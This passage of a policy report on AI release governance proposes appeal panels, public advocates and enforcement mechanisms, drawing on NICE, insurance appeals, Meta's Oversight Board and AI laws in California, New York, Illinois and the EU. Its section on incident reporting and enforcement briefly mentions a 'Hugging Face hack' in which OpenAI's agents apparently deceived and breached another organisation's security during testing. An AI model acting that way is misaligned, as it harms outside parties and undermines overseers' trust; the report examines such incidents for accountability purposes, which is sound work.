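| Could the reviewer have found a serious flaw? | Yes, with raw records and enough time for its own tests | Partly: it gets raw reasoning records and selected tests for six weeks, and OpenAI decides on any further requests |
| Who controls the text? | The reviewer, apart from listed kinds of secret | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information |
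| Will readers learn of refusals and disagreements? | Yes, in the report itself | Yes: Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI declined and can say if redactions affected its conclusions |
| Who sees the unredacted report? | A public body with power to act | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Can employees speak in confidence? | Yes, without the firm's permission | No, only researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
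| Does the review cover the release decision? | Yes, for the version on sale and before release | No; that is planned for the follow-up in 2027 |

A favourable report on these terms would be useful evidence about the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests on released models, but it would not show that OpenAI was right to release the models.

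## Letting people challenge a release decision

Some of the people a release endangers may still think it is a mistake after outside reviewers endorse it. Daniels and Sabin's revision and appeals condition requires that those people have a way to challenge the decision. In an appeal, someone must reconsider the particular decision and respond with reasons, whereas a firm can ignore what people submit through a complaint form.

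It is often unclear whether health systems, where the appeals condition originated, meet it. In *Describing practices of priority setting and resource allocation*, a survey on publicly funded health care, 35 participants (60%) answered "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether an appeals mechanism existed. Several pointed instead to the general right to complain about a health service.

### What an appeal has to settle

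In *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment*, a task force of two professional societies advises designers to state who may appeal, on what grounds and by when, who hears the appeal, and how they decide it. A product release also raises the questions of whether the release waits for the outcome of the appeal and what the appeal body can order.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has detailed rules for appeals against its advice to England's National Health Service on which new treatments to fund. Its *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023) allows appeals only from organisations that joined an assessment before the final draft, including the manufacturer, national patient groups and professional bodies. They have 15 working days to appeal, and must argue that NICE acted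 unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable in light of the evidence.

One of NICE's non-executive directors screens out points that fall outside those grounds or have no arguable basis. A panel of five, four of them independent of NICE, considers the rest, usually at a video hearing that the public can watch. The panel judges whether the committee reached its conclusion fairly and could reasonably justify it, not whether the treatment is worth buying. It can send the guidance back or request changes. NICE does not publish its final guidance until the appeal is over.

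Eli Lilly's appeal over donanemab, an infused drug for early Alzheimer's disease, shows how the fairness ground works. NICE had refused to recommend the drug. Infusion costs weighed heavily in the calculation, and Lilly received NHS England's explanation of its cost estimate only four days before the committee's deciding meeting. Analysing the figures later took 58 hours and, according to Lilly, exposed several errors. In NICE's *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026), the panel concluded that the data had decisively influenced the committee and that Lilly should have had more time, even though it had not asked for a delay. An AI company that first publishes its reasons on launch day gives its critics less time to respond than Lilly had.

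The right-hand column below adapts NICE's answers to the release of an AI model.

| Question | NICE | A possible rule for an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal? | Organisations that joined the assessment | Groups representing people at risk, anyone the firm refuses access, and a public advocate |
| On what grounds? | Unfair process, excess of powers, or an unreasonable conclusion | Unfair process, a misapplied criterion, an unreasonable conclusion, or reasons too thin to answer |
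| By when? | 15 working days after the final draft | Before each widening of access; later if new evidence appears |
| Who hears it? | Five people, four independent of NICE | Five people whom an outside body appoints |
| Does the decision wait? | Yes | Yes for published weights; otherwise access stays at its current stage |
| What can the panel order? | Reconsideration or changes to the guidance | Better reasons, new tests, restrictions or withdrawal |

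NICE's panel has good reason to defer, since five people at a short hearing cannot redo months of specialist work. But a panel reviewing a firm's release decision should defer less, because the firm profits from the product it is judging, whereas NICE earns nothing from the drugs it recommends. The release panel can leave the details of test design to specialists and still decide for itself what the firm's published criterion means and whether the evidence meets it.

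The remedy should match the fault. If the firm's reasons are too vague for critics to answer, the panel can order the firm to rewrite them within a few days. If the evidence concerns an earlier version of the model, it can order a new test. If one feature, such as fine-tuning, creates most of the danger, it can restrict that feature and leave the rest on sale. Withdrawal suits a product that fails the firm's criterion and would still fail it under any restriction. A panel that could only approve a release or withdraw it would probably hesitate to uphold a modest but sound objection.

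### Changing the rule behind a decision

Someone might accept that the break-in trial met the invented developer's 5-point limit and still think the limit is far too generous. An appeal against the release is the wrong place for that argument, because the panel decides whether the developer applied its limit correctly to this model, while a lower limit would affect every later model as well. A request to change the limit needs a slower procedure that is open to more people and doesn't require them to find a fault in any single release.

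Abiri recommends letting people challenge both individual decisions and the rules behind them. People who contest a decision should get an impartial second review on a published timetable, from reviewers who have access to what they need. The rules should be open to amendment on scheduled dates, and people should be able to petition for changes, to which the firm should have to respond. Abiri also wants remedies to correct the rule as well as the outcome. If several appeals succeed on the same ground, the firm probably has a bad rule, and correcting one release at a time will not fix it.

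Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. According to Just Security, its rulings on particular posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not, although a committee tracks and publishes what Meta does with them. A ruling on one post seldom affects many people, so Meta gives up little by accepting it. An AI company that accepted binding rulings on individual releases would give up much more, because each release can affect millions.

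A firm can also remove the right to appeal by changing what it calls a decision. NICE's *Faster alignment of technology appraisals with clinical guidelines trialled* describes how, in 2026, NICE updated its guidance on four diabetes drugs to match a new guideline and withdrew four other pieces of guidance. The updates remain open to appeal, but NICE called the withdrawals a "routing decision", which nobody can appeal. Its explanation was sensible, since the new guideline covers the drugs concerned and NICE expected patients to lose no choice. An AI company could avoid appeals with less justification by calling the launch of fine-tuning a product update. The right to appeal, like the duty to give reasons, should therefore depend on what a change does and not on what the firm calls it.

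### How often people appeal and how often it works

People with private health insurance in the United States can ask the insurer to reconsider a refusal. If it refuses again, they can take many kinds of case to independent clinicians. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, covers insurers that sell plans on the federal government's website, HealthCare.gov. *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (Clark, 2026) describes a study of independent reviews in New York state.

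The number of NICE appeals comes from NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*. The results of the appeals come from *The Second Coming of the Nice Appeal Process?* (Carr and Macaulay, 2021), which traced appeals up to December 2020.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two ways to challenge decisions about content and accounts. They can complain to the platform, which must consider the complaint, and can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually at little or no cost. That body cannot force the platform to comply. The figures below for outside settlement come from the European Commission, and those for the Oversight Board come from its annual report for 2022.

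| Route | How many used it | How often the decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's own review, HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | At least 262,982 of about 85 million refused claims, or 0.3% | About 34% |
| Independent review, same plans, 2024 | At least 5,881 claims | Unknown, because regulators withhold small numbers |
| Independent review, New York, May 2019 to December 2025 | 51,394 completed cases | 46.7% |
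| Appeals to NICE | 30 of 416 pieces of guidance, March 2019 to March 2024 | About 7 of 39 appeals, up to December 2020 |
| Oversight Board, 2022 | Nearly 1.3 million appeals, of which it decided 12 cases | 9 of 12 |
| Outside settlement, EU, first half of 2025 (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) | More than 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed disputes |

Only about one in 14,500 denied HealthCare.gov claims reached an independent reviewer. Many of the others may not have been worth appealing, because insurers often deny claims over paperwork, and lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons they recorded. Ignorance also plays a part, since only 34% of people with marketplace plans in KFF's 2023 survey knew they had a right to independent review.

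New York's overturn rate of almost half covers only refusals that reached independent review, so it does not measure how often insurers wrongly refuse claims overall. Patients usually reach review only after the insurer has refused twice, so their cases may be unusually strong. Reviewers may also receive information that the insurer never saw. The study had no comparison group and could not separate these explanations from bad decisions by insurers. Still, the share of refusals that reviewers overturned rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025, and Healthcare Dive reports that it ranged from about 36% at one insurer to 85% at another. A regulator could use differences of that size to choose which insurers to investigate.

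Winning an appeal does not always change the final decision. Carr and Macaulay had information on 39 appeals about individual drugs and treatments for very rare diseases. NICE's panels upheld about 15 of them, and about seven of those led to a substantially better recommendation. Manufacturers filed or joined roughly three-quarters of the appeals, which suggests that money and expertise help people use the process.

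Winning an appeal may not change the outcome quickly. NICE refused donanemab and a similar drug, lecanemab, in June 2025, and panels heard the manufacturers' appeals the following January. Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reported in March that both companies had won on several points. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026), NICE said in late July that lecanemab's maker had accepted the committee's assumptions as a basis for price talks, but Lilly, which makes donanemab, had not. More than a year after the refusal, neither appeal had yet led to NHS access.

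Meta's Oversight Board chooses which cases to hear, and in 2022 it decided about one for every 108,000 appeals. A few well-chosen rulings can guide how Meta treats similar posts, but a user who appeals has almost no chance of having their own case heard.

Most of this experience concerns people who were refused something they wanted. Insurance appeals are always of this kind, as were 23 of the 30 NICE appeals. Online platforms offer a closer precedent for challenging a release, because Meta's Oversight Board and the Digital Services Act both let people object when a platform leaves someone else's content online. These people want the firm to withdraw something it has allowed, as would an outsider endangered by an AI model.

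### What AI companies offer

OpenAI and Anthropic let customers ask for a review when the company closes their account. AI companies also accept reports of harmful outputs, jailbreaks and security flaws. Each of these routes deals with one account, one output or one flaw. Someone who thinks a model should not be on sale at all can tell the company, but none of these routes requires the company to reconsider the release or give a reasoned answer.

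The leading companies' safety frameworks leave any power to overrule a release with executives, directors or Anthropic's Trust, and none of them has a deadline for answering an outsider's challenge.

A firm could add an appeal process to its framework without waiting for a law. It would have to let someone else choose the appeal panel, since a panel it picked would raise the same doubts as a reviewer it picked. Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members, though the Board now recruits its own. Just Security recommends that the oversight body select members from open, worldwide nominations.

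### Speaking for people nobody can identify

The future victims of a product cannot come forward as patients can when an insurer refuses them, so a panel that waited for them would hear from almost nobody before a release. If anybody could appeal, the panel could receive more filings than it can handle.

Representative standing, which lets an organisation appeal on behalf of people it speaks for, is a practical compromise. NICE already allows it. The Independent's *Fury over decision to axe ‘last hope’ cancer treatment from NHS* reports that three charities appealed when NICE decided to stop funding Tecartus, a therapy for a rare blood cancer that affects about 600 people a year in the UK. Few of those patients could have prepared an appeal within 15 working days. If an AI model might help criminals attack computer networks, associations of hospitals, small businesses and local governments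 could appeal against its release on behalf of their members.

Representatives also have their own interests. A charity may depend on donations from a manufacturer, and a rival company may object to a release to delay a competitor. The panel can require every appellant to disclose its funding and commercial interests, then judge the evidence on its merits, since a rival may well be the first to notice a real flaw. It should also let a group join late if it can show it had no earlier reason to know its members were at risk. NICE closes its list when it issues the final draft. This suits an assessment that the relevant organisations already know about, but not a product launch, where the victims may come from any industry or country.

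Some groups at risk have no organisation to represent them. A public advocate could do so. This would be a lawyer or small office with a duty to argue for people outside the firm and the power to appeal without waiting for a client.

### Arguing against secret evidence

The advocate would also help when evidence is confidential. Critics who have not seen the decisive test results can't say where the firm went wrong, and the screener may then reject their appeal as too vague. NICE, for example, will not accept vague allegations of unfairness.

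In the donanemab case, Lilly's representatives said that the committee had barred them from answering criticisms of their long-term data, and the panel upheld the appeal on that ground too. Confidentiality may have contributed; a NICE official suggested that the chair might have been reluctant to discuss confidential data in the public part of the meeting. Outsiders who have never seen a firm's data are in a much weaker position than a company defending its own.

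An advocate with access to the unredacted file might point out that a filter performed badly against one type of disguised request. The panel could examine that point in private and publish its conclusion with as much of the reasoning as safety allows. Affected groups and employees, who need legal protection to speak freely, should be able to contact the advocate at any time. Like the special advocates in British terrorism cases, the advocate could not discuss the secret file with them, so the firm would still have to publish enough detail for critics to respond specifically.

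The advocate's independence depends on funding as much as access, because an advocate paid by one firm may hesitate to appeal against that firm. Just Security suggests an industry-wide fund for oversight bodies, because Meta is the only contributor to the trust that pays for its Oversight Board. The same fund could pay for a single advocate's office serving the whole AI industry, whose staff could then compare evidence across companies.

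### Hearing the appeal before the harm

An appeal to NICE can take eleven weeks to reach a hearing, even when NICE meets its own target. An organisation has three weeks to lodge the appeal, and NICE then aims to hold the hearing within eight more. That is slow by the standards of software, since an AI company could release a model, replace it and start training a third in not much more time. Just Security argues that a body which only responds to individual cases after harm is too slow for AI.

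A firm can make time for challenges by releasing the product in stages. According to *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*, the Israeli committee that chooses which treatments to fund publishes a ranking partway through its work, accepts letters of appeal and discusses them in a special session before making its final recommendations. A developer could likewise publish draft reasons, open the model to a limited group and hear objections before general sale. The limited stage would also give the panel evidence about how people use the model, which it could not have had on the first day.

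Not every appeal should hold up a release. A panel can order a pause when the objection is arguable, the possible harm is serious and the next stage would be hard to undo. It should set an end date and give reasons for any extension, so that a weak case can't block a product indefinitely. If the model stays on the developer's computers, a pause usually means keeping access at its current level, while for a planned release of weights it means delaying publication. Kembery and Reed suggest a monitored API period before a company publishes weights, which would also give the panel time to hear the case.

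An appeal can achieve less if the weights are already public, but the panel can still order the developer to pay for further tests, tell likely targets how to protect themselves, or keep the next version's weights private until it has corrected the fault.

### People harmed by a refusal or a delay

If only people who want less access are heard when a release decision is challenged, access will tend to be too limited. Suppose a developer offers a model that finds software flaws only to large security companies. A hospital with two computer technicians may be unable to get it, while the hospital's attackers use a rival developer's model. Kembery and Reed warn that excessive restriction could also leave decisions about advanced AI to fewer people, perhaps disadvantaging people from particular social and economic backgrounds.

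Appeals against refusal of access are the easiest kind to model on health insurance appeals, and the firm can correct a mistaken refusal by opening an account. The panel can also grant access on conditions, such as close monitoring. The firm should publish its eligibility rules, because applicants who don't know why it trusts others cannot argue that it should trust them too.

The firm also needs separate timetables for routine and urgent requests. In 2025, American insurers had 14 or 15 days, depending on the market, to decide standard requests for advance approval of care, and 72 hours to decide urgent ones, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. A hospital that is under attack and needs a defensive tool has a similar claim to an answer within three days.

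Delay harms people who are as hard to identify as the victims of a release, such as future patients for whom a discovery comes too late. Organisations that speak for them should be able to take part whenever someone else appeals against a release, so that the panel hears about the harm caused by waiting.

Since June 2025, an organisation that may want to appeal against a positive NICE recommendation has had to tell NICE within five working days. This lets NICE publish approvals two weeks earlier if nobody objects. Organisations appealing against a refusal still have the full 15 working days and don't have to give advance notice. Three of the four patient groups that answered NICE's consultation opposed the change. Opponents' main concern was the shorter time to decide whether to appeal.

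NICE's preference makes sense for treatments that a separate regulator has checked for safety. A firm that judges its own dangerous product has no such check, so it should give people who object to a release at least as much time as people who object to a refusal. When the arguments are evenly balanced, the panel should favour the option that is easier to reverse. This is usually the narrower release, but deaths caused by a delay are also irreversible, and the panel has to count them.

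### Reopening a decision

NICE's appeal panels do not accept new evidence, so an organisation with new data has to request a review of the guidance instead. This keeps appeals manageable. But the most useful evidence about an AI model tends to emerge after people start using it, so a firm that adopts this kind of appeal also needs a procedure for reopening decisions that were reasonable when they were made.

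Reopening a decision can change the outcome, as it did with the cancer therapy Tecartus. NICE first made the therapy available through a fund that pays for promising cancer drugs while doctors collect more data. It later concluded that Tecartus did not work as well in practice as in trials and recommended against continuing to fund it. Charities then challenged the new decision through an appeal.

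In Israel, by contrast, the law allows treatments to be removed from the funded list, but only by decision of a parliamentary committee, which manufacturers and other interested parties can pressure. Nobody uses this procedure, and even treatments that have proved clearly ineffective stay on the list.

To avoid that result, a firm can decide before the release what would trigger reopening the decision and what happens if it then fails to act. The hypothetical developer has already set two triggers, a bad result in its longer trial and an unrepaired jailbreak. It could add a serious incident in which its model plausibly played a part, and credible evidence from an outsider that an assumption the decision depended on was false. For these two additional triggers, it would publish a reasoned answer within ten working days. If it missed the deadline, access would return to the previous stage until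 it answered.

Triggers for review should also cover restrictions that may no longer be needed. A restriction that made sense when only one company could find a certain kind of flaw may protect nobody once a free model can find it too. The people the firm excluded should then be able to ask for a new decision.

### What 2,000 filings would require

To take an invented example, suppose a developer gives a new model to a limited group for 30 days before general sale and invites objections. The developer receives 2,000 filings, of which 100 have valid grounds. Each valid filing takes two hours from each of five panel members, so the panel has 1,000 hours of work. If each member works 30 hours a week, the panel needs almost seven weeks to finish, but the limited stage lasts just over four.

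The actual shortage of time is worse, because filing and screening also take time. If filings close on day 10 and screening ends on day 15, the panel has 15 days left, or about 320 hours. It can decide 32 of the 100 valid cases before general sale begins. At 15 minutes a filing, screening takes 500 hours, which would require about eight people starting on the first day.

| Arrangement | Panel-member hours | Time needed |
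|---|---|---|
| One panel hears each filing separately | 1,000 | 47 days |
| Three panels share the filings | 1,000 | 16 days |
| Four panels share the filings | 1,000 | 12 days |
| One panel hears 12 grouped issues, at 20 hours each | 240 | 11 days |

The easiest solution is to group filings, since many will make the same argument. Grouping also makes the process harder to sabotage. If a campaign produced 400 valid filings instead of 100, one panel would need almost 27 weeks to hear them separately, but grouped hearings on the same 12 issues would still take 11 days. An unusual objection could be overlooked in a group, so the public advocate should check the groups before the hearing. More panels would also help, but they might reach inconsistent decisions, and few people have the expertise to serve on them.

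Even the 11-day schedule leaves only four days to spare, and a single request for a new test could use them up. The panel should therefore start with the issues that could justify stopping the release. If it has not decided those issues by day 30, the developer should keep the model with the limited group until the panel decides them, up to the end date the panel sets. The developer can tell customers in advance that general sale will begin on day 31 or after the panel's ruling, whichever is later. If the next stage is publishing the weights, the developer should not announce a date until the panel has ruled.

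## Making the process binding on the firm

An appeal panel's ruling means little if the firm can ignore it, and published criteria and outside reviews mean little if the firm can drop them when they become expensive. Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition therefore calls for a voluntary or legal mechanism that makes the firm follow its process. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a record of who approved a release provides only "answerability", meaning that other people can ask that person to explain. Accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a penalty.

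| Mechanism | Who can act | On what evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board duties and special shares | Directors, and shareholders who sue them | The firm's internal files | A stopped release, a new chief executive, or damages paid to the firm |
| Customer contract | The customer | Whatever the contract lets it see | Termination or compensation |
| Insurance | The insurer | What the firm discloses to get cover | A higher price or no cover |
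| Statements to investors | Securities regulators and investors who lost money | Public filings compared with internal records | Fines, or compensation for investors |
| Employee protection | Employees | What they saw at work | An official inquiry, or a court order against retaliation |
| Liability | Injured people, and sometimes the state | Documents a court makes the firm produce | Compensation or a court order |
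| Safety law | A public authority | The firm's reports and an official investigation | Fines and, in the EU, withdrawal of the product |

### Boards and special shares

Directors are well placed to stop a release because they can demand the whole file before launch and can dismiss the chief executive. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors also have a duty to monitor serious safety risks. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. A judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle it. The money went to Boeing rather than the victims' families, because directors owe this duty to the company.

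AI companies have adopted structures that give directors more freedom to put safety before profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, though only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect a majority of the board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of the other shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent.

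In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to reorganise on certain conditions. One condition gives a safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI the authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, but outsiders cannot make the committee use this power.

Nobody knows how well such a power will work until somebody uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. *Who Can Say No?* calls an untested power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact", and asks organisations to state whether anyone has used or tested theirs.

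### Contracts, insurers and investors

A hospital group that buys an AI model could require the developer to follow its published criteria and give notice before changing them. If the developer broke this promise, the hospitals could end the contract or claim damages, but people outside the contract usually could not. A firm can serve them better by signing a contract with the body that appoints its appeal panel, so that this body could ask a court to enforce the panel's rulings. *Who Can Say No?* recommends a contract of this kind, with an outsider holding the power to stop a system, as a step between voluntary publication and legislation.

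Insurers can ask to see unpublished evidence before they agree to cover a firm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on the nuclear industry which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet the legal minimum. Good records can make insurance easier to get. But an insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, even if the damage is greater. An AI catastrophe could likewise cost far more than any insurer would cover.

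Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission $200 million over its statements about the safety of the 737 MAX. These rules can also lead companies to disclose facts that a safety policy does not bring out. For example, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. However, a company can satisfy its duty to investors by honestly warning them about a danger it imposes on everyone else.

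### Employees who report a breach

Employees may learn that a firm has broken a commitment long before outsiders do. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the Act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

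An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the employee can seek a court order and recover legal fees. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Illinois's law has similar protections. New York's has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general law. The EU offers an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with providers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that officials can use the tool to ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

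These protections may not cover cooperation with outside evaluators, which makes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 important. Colleagues could suspect that the company punished the researchers for being candid about the Hugging Face hack, but according to thezvi, its stated reason was improper information sharing. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping investigators the employer invited.

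SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but it does not list outside evaluators. An employee who reports a danger to an evaluator such as METR may therefore have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general. A firm can correct this by promising in its contracts that reports to its evaluators have the same protection, and by having an independent lawyer review any dismissal of someone who has worked with the evaluators.

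### Liability after harm

People who suffer harm can sue for negligence, and a court can make the firm hand over documents that it would never have published. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which tugboats without working radio receivers lost their cargo. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. An AI developer therefore can't defend an unsafe release just by showing that its rivals do the same. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

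A firm's published criteria can become evidence against it, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Legislators could counter this by requiring specific criteria, or by giving some protection from lawsuits to firms that publish demanding criteria and meet them.

### What four laws require of a release

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315). All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, including when it decides whether to release a model. By the day of release, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. These duties concern the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more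 than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice adds a duty to justify a release to the AI Office.

| Law | When it takes effect | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
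| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees compliance and writes rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

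None of the state laws forbids a dangerous release. New York's legislature came closest. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a developer from releasing a model it had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such ban, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

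Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider instead offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding.

All three state laws also allow a company to loosen its framework first and take up to 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. A developer could weaken a criterion, release a model under the new wording the next day, and publish its reasons weeks later. Requiring firms to apply the old criterion to any product already in testing would prevent this, but no state does so.

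The definition of a reportable incident leaves another gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term covers deaths, injuries, catastrophes, and deception by a model that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack apparently injured nobody, so whether a similar event qualifies would depend mainly on how a developer judged its agents' deception. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could breach other organisations' security.

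Outsiders have little power to start enforcement. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. In California, only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, although Wilson Sonsini notes that the law has no equally explicit ban on private suits. Members of the public can report incidents in all three states, but officials do not have to review the reports. In Europe, a business that builds on a general-purpose model can file a formal complaint against its provider, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The complaints tool for individuals does not cover the duties that apply to those models, according to Help Net Security, so a person endangered by a release cannot use it to challenge the provider's risk assessment.

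### Illinois's compulsory audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids developers to make payment depend on the audit's findings, and forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other. Under that second rule, Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's tools would probably disqualify Faculty as Anthropic's auditor.

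The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, and other material it reasonably needs. The company can require the auditor to read documents on company premises and take no notes. The audit report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, the company's reasons for it, and how much authority the staff in charge of safety actually have. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

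These terms are better than most evaluators have negotiated, but the auditor checks only whether the company has substantially complied with the law. That mostly means whether it followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. The company also chooses the auditor and sends state officials the redacted copy, so the officials may know little more than the public does.

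Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A firm that wants the audit to cover more than compliance can also ask for an opinion on whether the evidence supports its latest release decision.

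### What the fines would deter

California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just reached the law's $500 million threshold. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

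A fine deters a profit-seeking company only if the expected loss from breaking a rule exceeds the gain. Suppose a new model would bring a $50 billion company an extra $5 million in profit a day, and the tests its framework requires would delay the launch by 14 days. Skipping the tests would earn it an extra $70 million. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would cancel out less than five hours of that profit.

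Prosecutors could allege several violations, such as a false statement and a missing assessment. Cancelling the gain would take 70 violations at California's maximum penalty, or 24 under the New York and Illinois limits, which allow penalties of up to $3 million for later violations.

The expected cost of the EU's maximum fine would exceed the $70 million if the company thought it had more than a 4.7% chance of receiving it. But the Commission has to consider the seriousness and duration of the infringement, and may fine far less than the maximum. If the company expected a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed 47%. The percentage formula therefore helps a great deal, but its effect still depends on a regulator that investigates often and imposes large fines.

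An order to stop using a system can cost a company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that the bigger risk for companies is having to stop until they can show that the system complies. If the invented company earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, each day off that market would cost it about $34 million in sales, and 44 days would cost as much as the largest possible fine.

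### Enforcement so far

The largest American case arose from testing rather than a release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack in September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) then announced a formal demand for information that also covered other cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued on 16 November.

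According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state calls this a public nuisance and accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both kinds of claim are much older than SB 53 and are not subject to its $1 million limit. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

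In this untested case, Bonta argues that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, a company that ignores its published commitments could face a claim even where no AI law covers them. Companies might then keep their commitments or publish fewer of them.

The EU has begun using its powers by requesting information from companies. Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent formal requests in late August 2026 about model security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. More than 30 other companies received requests because they had not published summaries of their training data. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

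The Commission can go on to evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict sales or impose a fine. Civil society groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to support the use of all these powers and to build the capacity to check companies' claims rather than rely on them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

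None of these actions yet challenges a company's reasons for releasing a particular model. The New York and Illinois laws are not in force, so they have produced no cases.

### Governments under the same standard

A government can enforce a fair process on companies while following an unfair one itself. The AI Act gives providers a reasonable procedure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But people who think the Commission has been too lenient have no similar right to a hearing.

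The United States has been far less open about its testing of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By early August, officials had finished the framework for judging those models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that they had not published it. Neither the government nor the companies must release the results or say who took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell what standard the model had to meet.

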